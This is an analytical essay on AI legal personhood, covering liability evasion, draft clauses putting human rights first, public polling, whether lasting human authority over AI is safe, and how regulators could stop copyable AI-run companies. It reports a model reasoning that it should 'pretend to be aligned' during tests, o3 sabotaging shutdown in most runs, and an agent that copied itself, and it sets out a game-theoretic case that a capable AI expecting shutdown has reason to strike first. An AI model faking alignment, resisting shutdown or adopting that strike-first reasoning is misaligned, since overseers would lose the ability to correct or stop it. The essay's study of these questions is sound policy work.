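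*Robot Rights without Human Frights* (Fasel, 2025) gives a better version of the dignity argument. Most scholars who favour rights for AI base them on what each system can do, such as reason or feel. Suppose a court granted an AI system personhood because it passed a test of reasoning and self-awareness. Newborn babies and many people with advanced dementia would fail that test. Queen Mary University of London's summary, *Robot Rights Without Human Frights* (2023), says that this approach could undermine human equality, especially for vulnerable people. The Institute for Family Studies similarly predicts harsher attitudes towards people with disabilities. EJIL: Talk!'s *Robots and Human Rights* describes claims that future AI should have a higher legal status than human beings because of its greater cognitive abilities.

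Fasel would grant any robot rights to a whole group of robots, which he calls a "quasi species", so that courts would not have to judge each individual's abilities. This would protect a person with dementia, whose rights come from being human. But someone would still have to explain why a particular group of robots qualifies. If it qualifies because its members typically reason well, courts would be comparing groups by ability, and human beings might not rank first.

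Supporters of AI rights also argue that refusing personhood has a terrible history. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) that Black Americans could not be citizens, and married women in the Netherlands could not manage their own property until 1956. According to Brakel, the United Foundation for AI Rights has compared bans on AI personhood to the laws that denied women the vote. Brakel replies that the comparison presents corporate risk management as a civil rights campaign. The history shows that a confident majority can be badly wrong about who matters, but it does not establish that AI systems resemble the people those laws excluded, which depends on whether the systems have moral claims at all.

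The dignity argument therefore has force against any law that makes human-type rights depend on an ability test, but it is weak against a company-like status, which does not require intelligence.

### Escaping duties owed to people

In 2017 the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued that people would use AI persons to avoid the consequences of their own conduct. Their main example was the International Tin Council, a legal person that a group of governments had set up. The Council borrowed heavily to buy tin and keep the price of tin up, and ran out of money in 1985. Its creditors sued the governments, but in 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that only the Council owed the debts.

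Bryson, Diamantis and Grant observed that courts rarely pierce the corporate veil to hold the people behind a legal person liable, and that an advanced robot might have nobody behind it. They concluded that AI systems should never become legal persons.

The duties at stake include paying wages as well as compensating people for accidents. Suppose a parcel company has an AI person hire its 200 drivers, and the AI person underpays each of them by $3,000. The drivers win $600,000 in court, but the AI person has only $40,000, so each gets $200. The parcel company says it never employed them. Companies already use human subcontractors to avoid responsibility for wages in this way, and California responded with a 2014 law that makes many businesses share responsibility for the wages of workers supplied by labour contractors. If a similar rule covered AI persons, the drivers could collect the full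 $600,000 from the parcel company.

Companies already try to avoid duties without AI personhood. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026) describes how Character.AI told a Florida court that product liability law did not apply to its chatbot because it was a service, not a product. The judge declined to accept this argument in May 2025. When another family sued OpenAI over their son's death, the company invoked the First Amendment and noted that it offered ChatGPT "as is", with no promise of accuracy. The companies' willingness to make these arguments suggests that businesses would also use AI personhood if it helped them in court.

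Evasion is the best supported of the four fears, since it requires only that businesses keep doing what they already do. It is also the easiest to prevent, because a statute can provide that whoever originally held a duty keeps it. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant's conclusion that AI should never be a legal person therefore goes further than their argument supports, although their warning would be right about any statute without that provision.

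### A rule that human rights prevail

A statute could simply declare that human rights take priority over an AI person's rights. But a judge would need to know what this meant for a ballot, a bankruptcy or an unpaid invoice. A more useful version might read:

> 1. An AI person may not vote, hold public office, sign an official petition or serve on a jury.
> 2. An AI person receives nothing that the law gives to each person. Where the law limits each person's use of a public service, a human being shares one allowance with all the AI persons he or she controls.
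> 3. If an AI person cannot pay its debts, it must first pay what it owes human beings for injuries, wages and deposits.
> 4. If an AI person's right conflicts with a human being's life, health, liberty, home or political rights, the human being's right prevails. A court must choose the mildest measure that fully protects the human being.
> 5. A business that uses an AI person to perform a duty owed to a human being still owes that duty.

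The first clause leaves out campaign spending because American courts might well strike down a ban on it. They are less likely to strike down a ban on AI voting, since states already let only citizens vote in state elections.

Under the second clause, the 1,000 copies in the example could file 20 small claims a year in total instead of 20,000. This limit would work only if the state knew who controlled each AI person, because an owner could otherwise recruit 50 friends as controllers in name only. The limit would also need an exception for urgent cases, so that a controller who had reached it could still ask a court to review a shutdown.

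The order in which creditors are paid can greatly affect how much an injured person recovers from an insolvent AI person. Suppose an AI person fails with $600,000 in assets. It owes $400,000 to a bank with security over all those assets, a total of $300,000 to two suppliers, and $500,000 to an injured cyclist. Leaving aside legal costs, under ordinary bankruptcy rules the bank would get its full $400,000, and the suppliers and the cyclist would share the remaining $200,000 in proportion to their claims, so the cyclist would get $125,000. If human claims came before other unsecured claims, she would get the whole $200,000. If they also came before the bank's claim, she would get $500,000 and the bank $100,000.

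The bank would object that it could not safely lend to AI persons on those terms. It might charge more, but it might also insist on liability insurance before lending, which would help the next injured cyclist. The suppliers have a better complaint, since one could be a plumber who trades through a company and needs the money as much as the cyclist does. Federal law sets the order of payment in bankruptcy and gives priority to limited amounts of wages and deposits, but generally not to injury claims. Delaware could change the order only when an AI person wound up its affairs outside bankruptcy, so a complete rule would have to come from Congress.

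The fourth clause needs limits, or human beings could use it to cheat. A human builder who owes an AI person $5,000 for scaffolding should still have to pay, because no fundamental right of his is at stake. But suppose an AI person owns most of a valley's water rights and has sold the water to distant farms, and a drought leaves the town short of drinking water. The residents' health should come first, and the court could let the town take what it needs to drink at a fair price and leave the rest to the farms.

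Bryson, Diamantis and Grant proposed a narrower priority, under which human beings would prevail when their moral rights and a machine's carried equal weight. To apply this tie-breaker, a judge would have to weigh a machine's moral rights, which no one yet knows how to do. The clause above avoids this by listing the human interests that prevail. If Alexander and Simon are right about off-switches, suspension would usually be the mildest measure against a dangerous system.

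| Clause | Which fear it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No political rights | Copying, and some of the crowding in politics | Lobbying and campaign spending |
| No rights counted per copy | Copying, and crowding in courts and public services | Controllers in name only |
| Human claimants first in insolvency | Part of evasion | AI persons with no assets at all |
| Human rights prevail in a conflict | Crowding, where something essential is scarce | Ordinary competition for jobs, customers and attention |
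| Duties stay with the business | Evasion | Businesses that can't pay either |

None of the clauses deals fully with dignity. The fourth gives human beings legal priority regardless of their abilities, which would help the person with dementia, but it cannot control how people talk about machines. A legislature worried about this could also avoid the word "person" and call the new entity a company.

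### What the public thinks

Most Americans oppose legal rights for AI, and opposition has grown. Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports a nationally representative survey of 1,344 US adults from November 2026, with a margin of error of about three points. About 85 percent wanted AI to be subservient to humans, and 69 percent supported a ban on creating sentient AI. Gault's *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (2026) reports that 31 percent supported legal rights for AI.

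The full statement in the Sentience Institute questionnaire is "I support granting legal rights to sentient robots/AIs." In 2021, 37 percent agreed, far more than the roughly 15 percent forecasters had predicted. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) gives a figure of 38 percent for 2023, so the decline came later. The institute wants people to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the decline.

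Support was even lower in a poll of 2,585 registered voters that Noble Predictive Insights conducted for The Center Square (2026) from 1 to 4 June. According to Brakel, 77 percent said that AI should always be a tool under human control, and only 11 percent said that advanced AI systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. Wording probably explains much of the difference from the Sentience Institute's 31 percent, since the institute asks people to imagine sentient systems. Its published method also leaves out anyone who answers "No opinion".

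Neither of these questions was about a company-like status with a short list of capacities, so they are poor evidence of what voters would think of Delaware's draft. They are better evidence of what the public thinks about granting AI systems rights for their own sake, and even there support varies with the kind of protection. In the November survey, 51 percent supported welfare standards to protect sentient AI, about 20 points more than supported legal rights.

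## Is lasting human authority over AI persons safe and justified?

Most proposals for keeping AI systems under human authority assume that people are safer if they can shut a system down whenever they choose. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026), who also worked on the A-corp proposal, argue that this power makes people less safe when the system is sufficiently capable, because a system that expects to be shut down has a reason to strike first. Their argument applies to systems that plan strategically, have goals that conflict with human goals, and are about as capable as people, whether or not those systems are conscious or deserve anything. People can easily switch off a weaker system, and a far stronger one could defeat them regardless of the law. Salib and Goldstein thought that AI systems at the time of writing were too weak to pose this problem.

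### Why each side would strike first

Under current law an AI system is property, so its owner may retrain or delete it, and the police and courts would support the owner if the system resisted. Salib and Goldstein count shutdown, retraining and total control as attacks on the system, since each stops it from pursuing its goals, and they count anything the system does to stop people from pursuing their goals as an attack by the system. Each side can also leave the other alone. The payoffs assigned to these choices are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter.

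| | People leave the AI system alone | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI system leaves people alone** | 3,000 each | AI system 0, people 5,000 |
| **The AI system attacks** | AI system 5,000, people 0 | 1,000 each |

If an AI system expects people to attack it, attacking gives it a payoff of 1,000 and submitting gives it nothing. If it expects them to leave it alone, attacking gives it 5,000 and peace gives it 3,000. Attacking is the better choice in both cases, and the same is true for people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the system does not help, because it already expects to lose everything.

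A right not to be deleted might help, but only if the payoffs were right. Suppose that under such a right, a system that obeyed would get 1,500 and people would get 3,500. The system would obey, since fighting gets it only 1,000. But if a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would work. The system would need more than 1,000 to obey, which would leave people with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. People would also be tempted to break their promise not to delete the system, because whatever it gained from the right would come out of their share.

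### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein would instead let capable AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. Suppose a system can design vaccines and wants computing time for its own project. Without an enforceable contract, neither side trades, because whoever performs first can be cheated. With one, each side gains 3 from each exchange. A surprise attack could gain either side 5,000, but it would end the trade, which could otherwise continue indefinitely. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

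| | People keep trading | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI system keeps trading** | More than 5,000 each | AI system 0, people 5,000 |
| **The AI system attacks** | AI system 5,000, people 0 | 1,000 each |

The two sides could not simply sign a peace contract, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce a series of contracts, each for a single vaccine.

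People would need something to sell, even to a system that was better than them at everything. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She should still pay an accountant $300 to do it, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. Likewise, a system short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers. But if it was short of energy, which people also need, it would have reason to seize the supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

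Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But these studies are weak evidence about AI systems, which might not need people as much as people need each other.

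### What a power to revoke does to the promise

Trading rights don't guarantee peace. In the second table, each side does best by trading if it expects the other to trade, and by attacking if it expects an attack. The argument therefore depends on the AI system expecting people to trade rather than attack.

With these payoffs, even a small risk of losing its rights can make attacking worthwhile for the system. Suppose there is a fixed chance after each exchange that officials will cancel the system's rights and shut it down for good. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the system can expect about 1,000 exchanges worth 3,000 in total, less than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. Trade is worth more only if the chance is below about 1 in 1,667. With one exchange a day, that is roughly a 20 percent chance of revocation in a year. The payoffs are invented, so the exact threshold means little. But if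 officials can revoke the system's rights for any reason, behaving well does not guarantee that it will keep them.

A legislature has this kind of power if it can cancel an AI person's status without giving a reason, and so does an official who can suspend a company for almost any reason, as in Delaware's draft. A power to revoke rights only for breaking known rules is different. The system can avoid most of the risk by obeying those rules, so the prospect of losing its trade gives it a reason to obey.

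Salib and Goldstein rely on this distinction. They would attach duties to an AI system's rights, such as not buying weapons or political influence and not improving its own abilities without human oversight. A system might also have to report how it uses computing power and give regulators copies of its weights. They think giving AI systems rights to privacy, reproduction and self-improvement would make people less safe. Their argument is therefore mainly an objection to arbitrary power, and it is compatible with licensing, inspection and suspension for cause.

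Salib and Goldstein are less consistent in answering some people's fear that granting rights would be a point of no return. They reply that people would unite to override the rights if AI systems did something frightening. That may reassure the public, but if every system can lose its rights because of what one system did, good behaviour offers each of them less protection.

A fixed end date causes a similar problem. In the model, the payoff from attacking replaces everything the attacker has already earned. More realistically, an attacker would keep those earnings, so only future exchanges would affect its decision. A system with 1,000 exchanges left before a scheduled shutdown could expect to earn 3,000 from them, less than it would gain by attacking. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation depends on having no predetermined last round. Sunset clauses for AI persons could therefore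 make a capable system more dangerous as the end date approached, even though they look cautious.

### Weaknesses in the safety argument

The most obvious objection is that a system could use its earnings to become more powerful. Salib and Goldstein answer that, without rights, conflict is practically certain, so at worst rights delay it. But that certainty comes from the payoffs they chose. They also concede that delay could be disastrous. A system that people might have defeated at first could buy computing power until it no longer needed them or faced a threat from them, and then attack. They propose duties to prevent this, but enforcing them would require the same monitoring and off-switches as any other form of human control. Hoel and Aguirre's warning about a "rights monster" is a broader version of the same concern.

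The model also assumes that the AI system is a single player with stable goals. Developers often retrain and replace AI systems, and a new version might not want what the old one was trading for. The old version's record of honest trades would then be weak evidence of how the new one would behave. Even a system with stable goals might have no use for decades of trade, because it wants something that nobody will sell or wants it within days.

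People also act separately, and their interests can conflict. Trade may benefit humanity as a whole, but a politician could win an election by promising to cancel it. Salib and Goldstein make a similar point about existing law, under which an AI company gains from shutting down a misaligned system while everyone else shares the risk of retaliation.

People may also have better options. In the table, the system gets 1,000 for fighting back and nothing for submitting. If monitoring and reliable off-switches made resistance hopeless, the system would gain nothing by fighting, and the reason to strike first would disappear. Salib and Goldstein accept this for weak systems. Their model therefore shows a danger only when people claim authority they cannot enforce. People could also wait to build such systems until developers know how to align them, meaning to give them the goals people intend.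 Salib and Goldstein say this might be wise but doubt that governments could achieve it.

The argument gives legislators a good reason to limit arbitrary power over capable systems before those systems exist, but a much weaker reason to give up the power to stop them.

### What if the system itself matters?

Even if human authority were safe, it might be unjust. This is a weak objection to dissolving an AI-run company because, as Alexander, Simon and Pinard explain in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), the law creates companies, whereas it merely recognises human beings as persons. Retraining or deleting the model that runs the company is harder to justify if the model has moral status, whether or not it is a legal person.

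The law has been wrong before about who matters, as it was about slaves and married women. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, law professor Simon Chesterman quotes the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone: "husband and wife are one person, and the husband is that person". More recently, a New York court refused to free a chimpanzee named Tommy because rights come with duties, which it said a chimpanzee cannot bear. Critics replied that infants and people in comas are legal persons even though they cannot bear duties either.

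Chesterman nevertheless thinks it is dangerous to compare AI systems with people the law once excluded. Those people could suffer, whereas in his view machines only simulate a response. A system trained on human writing can produce a moving plea for its life whether or not it feels anything. His policy is "guardianship today, openness tomorrow". He also observes that the circle of legal persons "rarely shrinks", which makes it more important not to widen it by mistake.

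It would be hard to tell when AI systems had begun to matter morally. Chesterman would wait until, among other things, a machine "demonstrably experiences the world", but no accepted test could demonstrate this. Salib and Goldstein note that the science of consciousness is young and has several competing theories. A legislature that waited for proof might never act, even if the systems had mattered for years.

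The usual methods of keeping AI safe might harm the AI. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that earlier research on AI welfare identified confinement, surveillance, modification and shutdown as apparent harms, and that all four are standard tools of oversight. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) adds that many safety tests work by deceiving a model about its situation. Experts disagree about what to do. One view collected in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) is that safety and welfare are likely to conflict. Another is that people will protect AI welfare only if they benefit too, so its supporters should promote contract and property rights that also make humans safer.

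*Against Coercion* (2026) goes much further, proposing that advanced systems have an inalienable right to own their weights and the computing resources they need to exist. A regulator could then presumably never confiscate that hardware, even after a serious crime. This would also undermine Salib and Goldstein's plan, because a system has less reason to obey the rules if it cannot lose what it values most.

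*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) argues that there is less conflict, because people can give a system moral consideration and still interrupt and correct it. It also argues that a strong refusal to be deleted does not prove that the system has welfare, and that researchers should prefer reversible changes and delete as little as possible. The argument is convincing for suspension, but retraining is harder to justify because it may change the goals and character that made the system matter. Keeping a copy of the earlier version would at least let someone restore it.

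Developers could also try to avoid the problem by building AI that is provably non-conscious, as *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) recommends. Such AI would have no moral claim of its own against shutdown, so human authority over it might be just, but proving that it isn't conscious would require an accepted account of consciousness. It could also still be unsafe, because a system with goals can have a reason to resist shutdown even if it has no feelings.

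### Children, wards and people in quarantine

The law already gives some people authority over others who matter just as much, such as children. Parents decide a great deal for a child, but they must look after the child's interests, and their authority ends at a known age. The comparison supports giving an AI system more freedom in stages, but it fails because nobody knows when an AI system's judgement becomes reliable, whereas people know roughly how children mature. It also fails because parents may not rewrite a child's personality or replace the child with a better-behaved one.

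A ward is a person whose affairs a guardian manages, often an adult whom a court has found unable to manage them. Comparing an AI system to a ward makes sense if the system makes foolish bargains. Salib and Goldstein mention chatbots that customers have talked into large discounts, and compare them with children, who can usually cancel their contracts. The ward comparison doesn't fit a system that is more capable than its guardian and worrying because of its goals. An official who shuts down such a system is protecting the public and should not claim to be acting for the system's own good.

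Quarantine is a closer match because it is based on danger to others and does not require wrongdoing. Alexander and Simon draw on it and on the law for committing people to psychiatric hospitals. They cite *Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005), in which Swedish authorities had kept a man with HIV under isolation orders for almost seven years, including about a year and a half in hospital against his will. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Sweden because officials had not first considered less severe measures. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the US Supreme Court required "clear and convincing" evidence before a state could commit someone to a psychiatric hospital indefinitely.

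Even quarantine is an imperfect comparison, because doctors can test for an infection but nobody can test whether an AI system's goals are safe. The system's suspension might therefore never end. If the state needed clear and convincing evidence of danger, it might have to release a system it had good reason to fear, but if the system had to prove it was safe, it might stay off forever. Suspension is still easier to justify than detention in one respect. A patient in isolation loses part of a limited life, whereas Alexander and Simon compare a suspended system to a person in dreamless sleep who doesn't age.

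### Values that nobody can verify

The best argument for keeping the final say with people is that nobody can yet verify what a capable AI system values. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of its model Claude to have an unwanted goal, to see whether it would hide the goal during safety tests. The model reasoned that it should "pretend to be aligned" until it had passed. So a system that passes its tests and honours its contracts may still have dangerous goals.

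Wrongly withholding a power from an AI system is also easier to correct than wrongly granting one. A government that withholds a power from a trustworthy system can grant it the next year, but an untrustworthy system given immunity from shutdown may use that year to make sure that nobody can take the immunity back.

Anthropic makes a version of this argument in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026 and uses in training. When Claude's aims conflict, it should generally put safety first, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic's reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. This is one developer's policy for its own product, and a company that sells AI has commercial reasons to want it controllable. The policy covers how the model should behave and doesn't address how officials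 may treat it. Because the policy is tied to the current phase, someone will eventually have to decide when that phase is over.

But some mistakes in the other direction are also irreversible, such as deleting a system that mattered or mistreating thousands of copies for years. Uncertainty about a system's values therefore justifies a power to stop it at any time, but rarely justifies deleting it if secure storage would protect people equally well. Storage also seems affordable. Alexander and Simon report that Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists.

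A guarantee of storage might make people safer too. Alexander and Simon argue that a system has less reason to resist suspension if the law guarantees that the suspension is reversible and subject to review. In the first table, submitting is worth nothing to the system and fighting is worth 1,000. If the chance of being restarted were worth 1,200, the system would rather submit. Salib and Goldstein doubt that people would keep such promises, because people lose whatever the system gains. Storage is a partial exception, since people would lose very little compared with what the system might gain. The guarantee would not reassure a system that cared only about finishing an urgent task, and a permanent suspension is hardly different from deletion.

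### Limits that leave the off-switch working

Procedure is one way to limit human authority. Alexander and Simon imagine a trusted monitoring AI, without personhood, that would immediately suspend a dangerous system. A board would then decide whether to restart the system, after hearing from an agent the system had chosen in advance to argue for it. If the system stayed off, the board would periodically review the decision. Courts would scrutinize compulsory retraining especially closely.

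The riskiest part of this plan is seating AI persons on the board alongside humans. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* warns that an AI agent that regards shutdown as a harm may have a motive to shield other agents from it, although researchers have not shown that this leads current models to collude. AI systems could give evidence to the board, but humans should make the decision. The monitoring AI raises the original problem, because somebody has to verify its values too.

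For an AI-run company, the owner's ability to ask a court to review a shutdown is enough. If the system had moral status, the owner might be the wrong person to speak for it. An owner who wanted to save on storage could agree to a deletion that the system had strong reason to oppose. A human advocate independent of the owner could argue against the deletion without being able to delay a suspension.

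A legislature could also protect AI systems from cruelty without giving them any legal powers. Chesterman suggests that laws against wantonly destroying social robots could resemble animal cruelty laws, though their main purpose would be to protect human feelings. Kurki's imagined Robot Welfare Act would work similarly. Such a law might forbid tormenting thousands of copies of a system for entertainment, but allow a deceptive safety test with a documented purpose. Human inspectors would enforce it, so the system would gain no money and no right to sue.

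This would reduce people's safety only slightly, but it might also do little to protect the systems. Salib and Goldstein note that factory farming remains legal and common although the animals can suffer. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* warns against giving systems an incentive to display distress, so inspectors would also need to judge how people treated a system rather than how much it complained.

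The remaining option is scheduled review. Rost objects to bans that nobody has to reconsider, and the same objection applies to permanent authority over AI systems. But the power to suspend should not lapse automatically, because a deadlocked legislature could leave the state unable to stop a dangerous system. It would be safer to keep the power in force and have an independent body review it every few years. The body would report on whether anyone could verify a system's goals, whether the evidence of AI welfare had changed, and how often officials had suspended systems without good reason, and legislators would have to vote on its recommendations. A capable system would then have some prospect of more freedom, and would not face a fixed date on which it expected to lose everything.

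How much justification officials need should depend on whether anyone can undo what they do.

| Power over the AI system | Can people undo it? | A reasonable requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend it | Yes, if they store its weights and state | Reasonable grounds to suspect danger, with a prompt review afterwards |
| Retrain it | Partly, if they keep the earlier version | Evidence that a milder restriction would not work |
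| Delete it | No | A court finding that even a stored copy would be too dangerous |

Officials could sometimes meet the last requirement. A stored copy of a system that can design new pathogens would be worth stealing, and a thief might be able to switch it back on. The court would have to weigh that danger against a moral claim that nobody could confirm or rule out.

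## Can regulators reach an AI person that can be copied and moved abroad?

A court may have the legal right to stop an AI system but be unable to do so. Suppose Delaware makes the AIC a permanent form of company, and one called Ostler AIC uses an agent to sell hotel rooms to travel agencies. Ostler banks in New York and rents a model that runs on servers in Ohio and Ireland. If the agent starts selling rooms that don't exist, Delaware can dissolve Ostler, but Delaware's officials can't enter an Irish data centre. The Irish police could seize the servers there, but Ireland can't dissolve a Delaware company.

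### What would an order stop?

An order against an AI person has to name something that somebody can stop. It could name the model's weights, a running instance (one active copy of the model), an account (a login with a developer or hosting firm, along with the instructions and memory stored under it), or the registered company.

| What the order names | What suspending it stops | What can carry on |
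|---|---|---|
| The weights | Every system that uses the copies within reach, including other customers' systems | Copies elsewhere |
| A running instance | One task or conversation | New instances of the same model, which can start within seconds |
| An account | The agent's access through that login, and often its memory | The same instructions under a new account or on another model |
| The registered company | New contracts and lawsuits, and use of the company's money | The software, on any computer whose owner will run it |

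*How to Count AIs* uses a story set in 2030 to show how hard it is to choose among these. Somebody lets a Claude agent speed up a home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been piggybacking on a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell whether the eighteen Claudes were one actor or eighteen.

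Punishment would be useless if the law were wrong about which copies of an AI agent to hold responsible. In the article's example, Anna and Betty are identical twins, and the legal system always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If both are happy as long as either succeeds, Anna will confess to everything so that Betty can carry on. Copies of an AI agent could be rivals or share a goal, and a regulator may not know which.

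A legislature can avoid much of this puzzle by making the company the legal person. Alexander and colleagues distinguish fictional persons such as companies, which the law creates, from human beings, whose legal identity the law recognises. With a company as the legal person, legislators only have to decide which software, hardware and outputs it answers for. To give an AI system legal identity, officials would have to decide which individual they were registering, even though the system might run on servers in several countries and change with every update.

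Alexander and colleagues tentatively prefer legal identity for some future humanlike systems, which could receive an "existence certificate" in place of a birth certificate, because people may want to marry such systems or leave them money, and a company can't stand in for a spouse. For a regulator trying to stop a fraud, a company is the better choice. Once somebody had copied a certified system, an official holding its certificate might not know which copy it described.

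Choosing the company still leaves the problem that a court can end it without touching the software. Alexander and colleagues compare this to a court dissolving a grandfather's art supply business, after which the grandfather would still be there. In Ostler's case, dissolution would change an entry in Delaware's records and start the process of paying creditors. Company law doesn't require anyone to delete the weights, a file that the developer owns and other customers are using. The Delaware General Assembly's draft would require an owner to swear that it can "terminate" its agent, but it does not define the word. An owner could take it to mean closing one account, while an official might expect the owner to erase every copy of the agent's instructions and memory.

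*How to Count AIs* treats dissolution as a shutdown even if the weights survive. It compares weights without money or computing power to DNA in a test tube. The comparison holds only if nobody else will run the weights. A criminal who had downloaded the model could run it on a private computer the same day, without registering a company or opening a bank account.

### Which sanctions work on software?

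A fine can influence an agent only if it threatens something the agent is trying to achieve. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect that fines usually will, and they built an online simulation in which language models adjust their behaviour as legal penalties change. The simulation is evidence that models can take a penalty into account, but it is weaker evidence about a working business, where the owner may have told the agent to maximise this month's sales and the fine would arrive next year.

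Without a licence, Ostler's agent would no longer be allowed to sell rooms, but it could still do so just as easily unless booking sites and payment firms checked for one. Closing Ostler's bank account is more effective because it stops customers' money from arriving, whatever the agent's goals are. The agent might then ask for payment in digital currency. Companies that issue dollar-backed coins can usually freeze them, but nobody can freeze bitcoin in a private wallet without the key.

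Cutting off computing power is the most reliable sanction because software cannot run without it. This would stop even an agent that ignored every incentive. The sanction could still fail if the owner used a second hosting firm or a model small enough to run on an office computer.

Deleting an AI system destroys only the copies that someone finds, and the prospect of deletion may make the system harder to stop. *How to Count AIs* cites July 2025 tests by the research group Palisade in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy. Regulators would therefore do well to suspend a system before it learns that they may delete it.

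| Sanction | Effect on the software | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Only if the agent's goals depend on the money | The owner loses money, up to the limit of its liability |
| Loss of licence | None, unless other businesses check | The owner loses a lawful market |
| Loss of banking | It can't receive or spend ordinary money | The owner and creditors may have to wait for theirs |
| Loss of computing power | It stops on that provider's machines | Customers lose the service |
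| Deletion | Permanent for the copies found | The developer or owner loses an asset |

Because most of these sanctions have gaps, a regulator also needs the power to stop a bad owner from starting again. Under Delaware's draft, the Attorney General can ask the Court of Chancery, on five days' notice, to bar an AIC that hasn't paid its annual tax from all business. The court can also ban someone from acting as a company's registered agent for legal papers, but it can't ban someone from owning AICs. During the trial, the committee could refuse a bad owner's next application, but a permanent scheme would need an express ban.

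### How Delaware could export an AI person

American states have recognised one another's companies for nearly two centuries. In *Bank of Augusta v. Earle* (1839), a man in Alabama refused to pay on bills that out-of-state banks had bought there, arguing that a bank had no legal existence outside the state that chartered it. The US Supreme Court ruled for the banks. It held that, as a matter of courtesy between states, a company can make contracts in another state unless that state forbids it.

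A company formed in one state normally registers as a foreign company before opening an office in another. Its home state's law still governs its internal affairs and usually determines whether its owners are liable for its debts. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a state may not refuse to register a foreign LLC because its home state's law is different, but registration gives the company no power that a local LLC lacks. An AIC might fall outside these rules because Delaware's draft does not call it an LLC. Courts in other states would then have to decide how far to respect its owner's liability shield.

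A Utah judge might have to enforce Ostler's contracts even if the judge read the state's ban on AI personhood as covering Ostler. Suppose a travel agency in Salt Lake City owes Ostler $80,000. If a permanent law kept the draft's rule that the Court of Chancery hears disputes over an AIC's transactions, Ostler's owner could sue there, win, and take the judgment to Utah. The Constitution requires states to honour one another's judgments. In *Fauntleroy v. Lum* (1908), the Supreme Court made Mississippi enforce a Missouri judgment for a gambling debt, even though the gambling was a crime under Mississippi law.

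Utah could still restrict much of what an AI-run company from another state does there. It could apply its own consumer law to the company's sales in Utah, and Delaware's draft accepts that another state's law may govern an injury claim. A state that recognises a company also does not have to grant it a professional licence. Morrison Foerster describes a Delaware rule against licensing nonhuman entities as nurses or doctors, which would presumably also apply to an AI-run company from Nevada.

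But a state can't close its market to companies from elsewhere. Mississippi's courts refused to enforce a Tennessee merchant's contract with a local farmer because the merchant had not registered in Mississippi, and the Supreme Court held in *Allenberg Cotton Co. v. Pittman* (1974) that this interfered with interstate trade. States have more freedom when they treat local and out-of-state companies alike. In 2023 the Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. By the same reasoning, Utah would have a better chance of defending a rule that every company selling there must have a human who can stop its AI agent than a rule only for Delaware's companies.

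An American court can also act against property when the owner is absent or unknown. Alexander and colleagues mention a 1941 case that the federal government brought against packages of "Mrs. Moffat's Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness". The powders were not legal persons, but this form of lawsuit let the court decide what should happen to goods within its territory. A legislature could allow similar cases against servers that run an unregistered agent, though an order to close one account would do less damage to other customers on the same machine. Neither measure would reach Ostler's servers in Ireland.

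### Recognition abroad

Other countries have no general duty to recognise American judgments or companies, but many have agreed to recognise the companies. A 1954 treaty obliges Germany to recognise the legal status of companies formed in the United States. An AIC would have a strong argument that the treaty covers it. However, no court has considered such a company, and a German judge might refuse to recognise it on public policy grounds.

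A permissive country inside the European Union would have an even better route for getting its AI companies accepted in other member states. In the *Centros* case (1999), a Danish couple registered a company in Britain, where it never traded, to avoid Denmark's minimum capital requirement. The EU's highest court held that Denmark could not refuse to register the company's Danish branch for that reason, though it could still act against fraud. If Malta or Cyprus created a company form for AI agents, other member states could expect the same argument, which would be strongest if they refused the company outright.

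An AI system's legal identity would be harder to move abroad than the system itself. Alexander and colleagues expect individual states to set their own policies on registering AI systems, since no world court decides such questions, and they recommend a process guided by the United Nations to limit conflicts. One country might let a human marry a robot while its neighbour treated the robot as property. They also point out that in the United States, disputes over enslaved people who had lived in free states helped lead to the Civil War. A host country that regarded an AI system as property could seize it at the border despite its registration elsewhere, unless a treaty prevented this.

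### Why a state might be lenient

Delaware has a strong financial reason to attract companies. More than 2 million have their legal home there, and according to Spotlight Delaware their taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. If 100,000 AICs registered, the annual tax of $1,000 on each would add $100 million, about 5 percent of what companies now pay. The draft also ranks this tax ahead of an insolvent AIC's other debts, so the state would be paid before other creditors, such as a defrauded travel agency.

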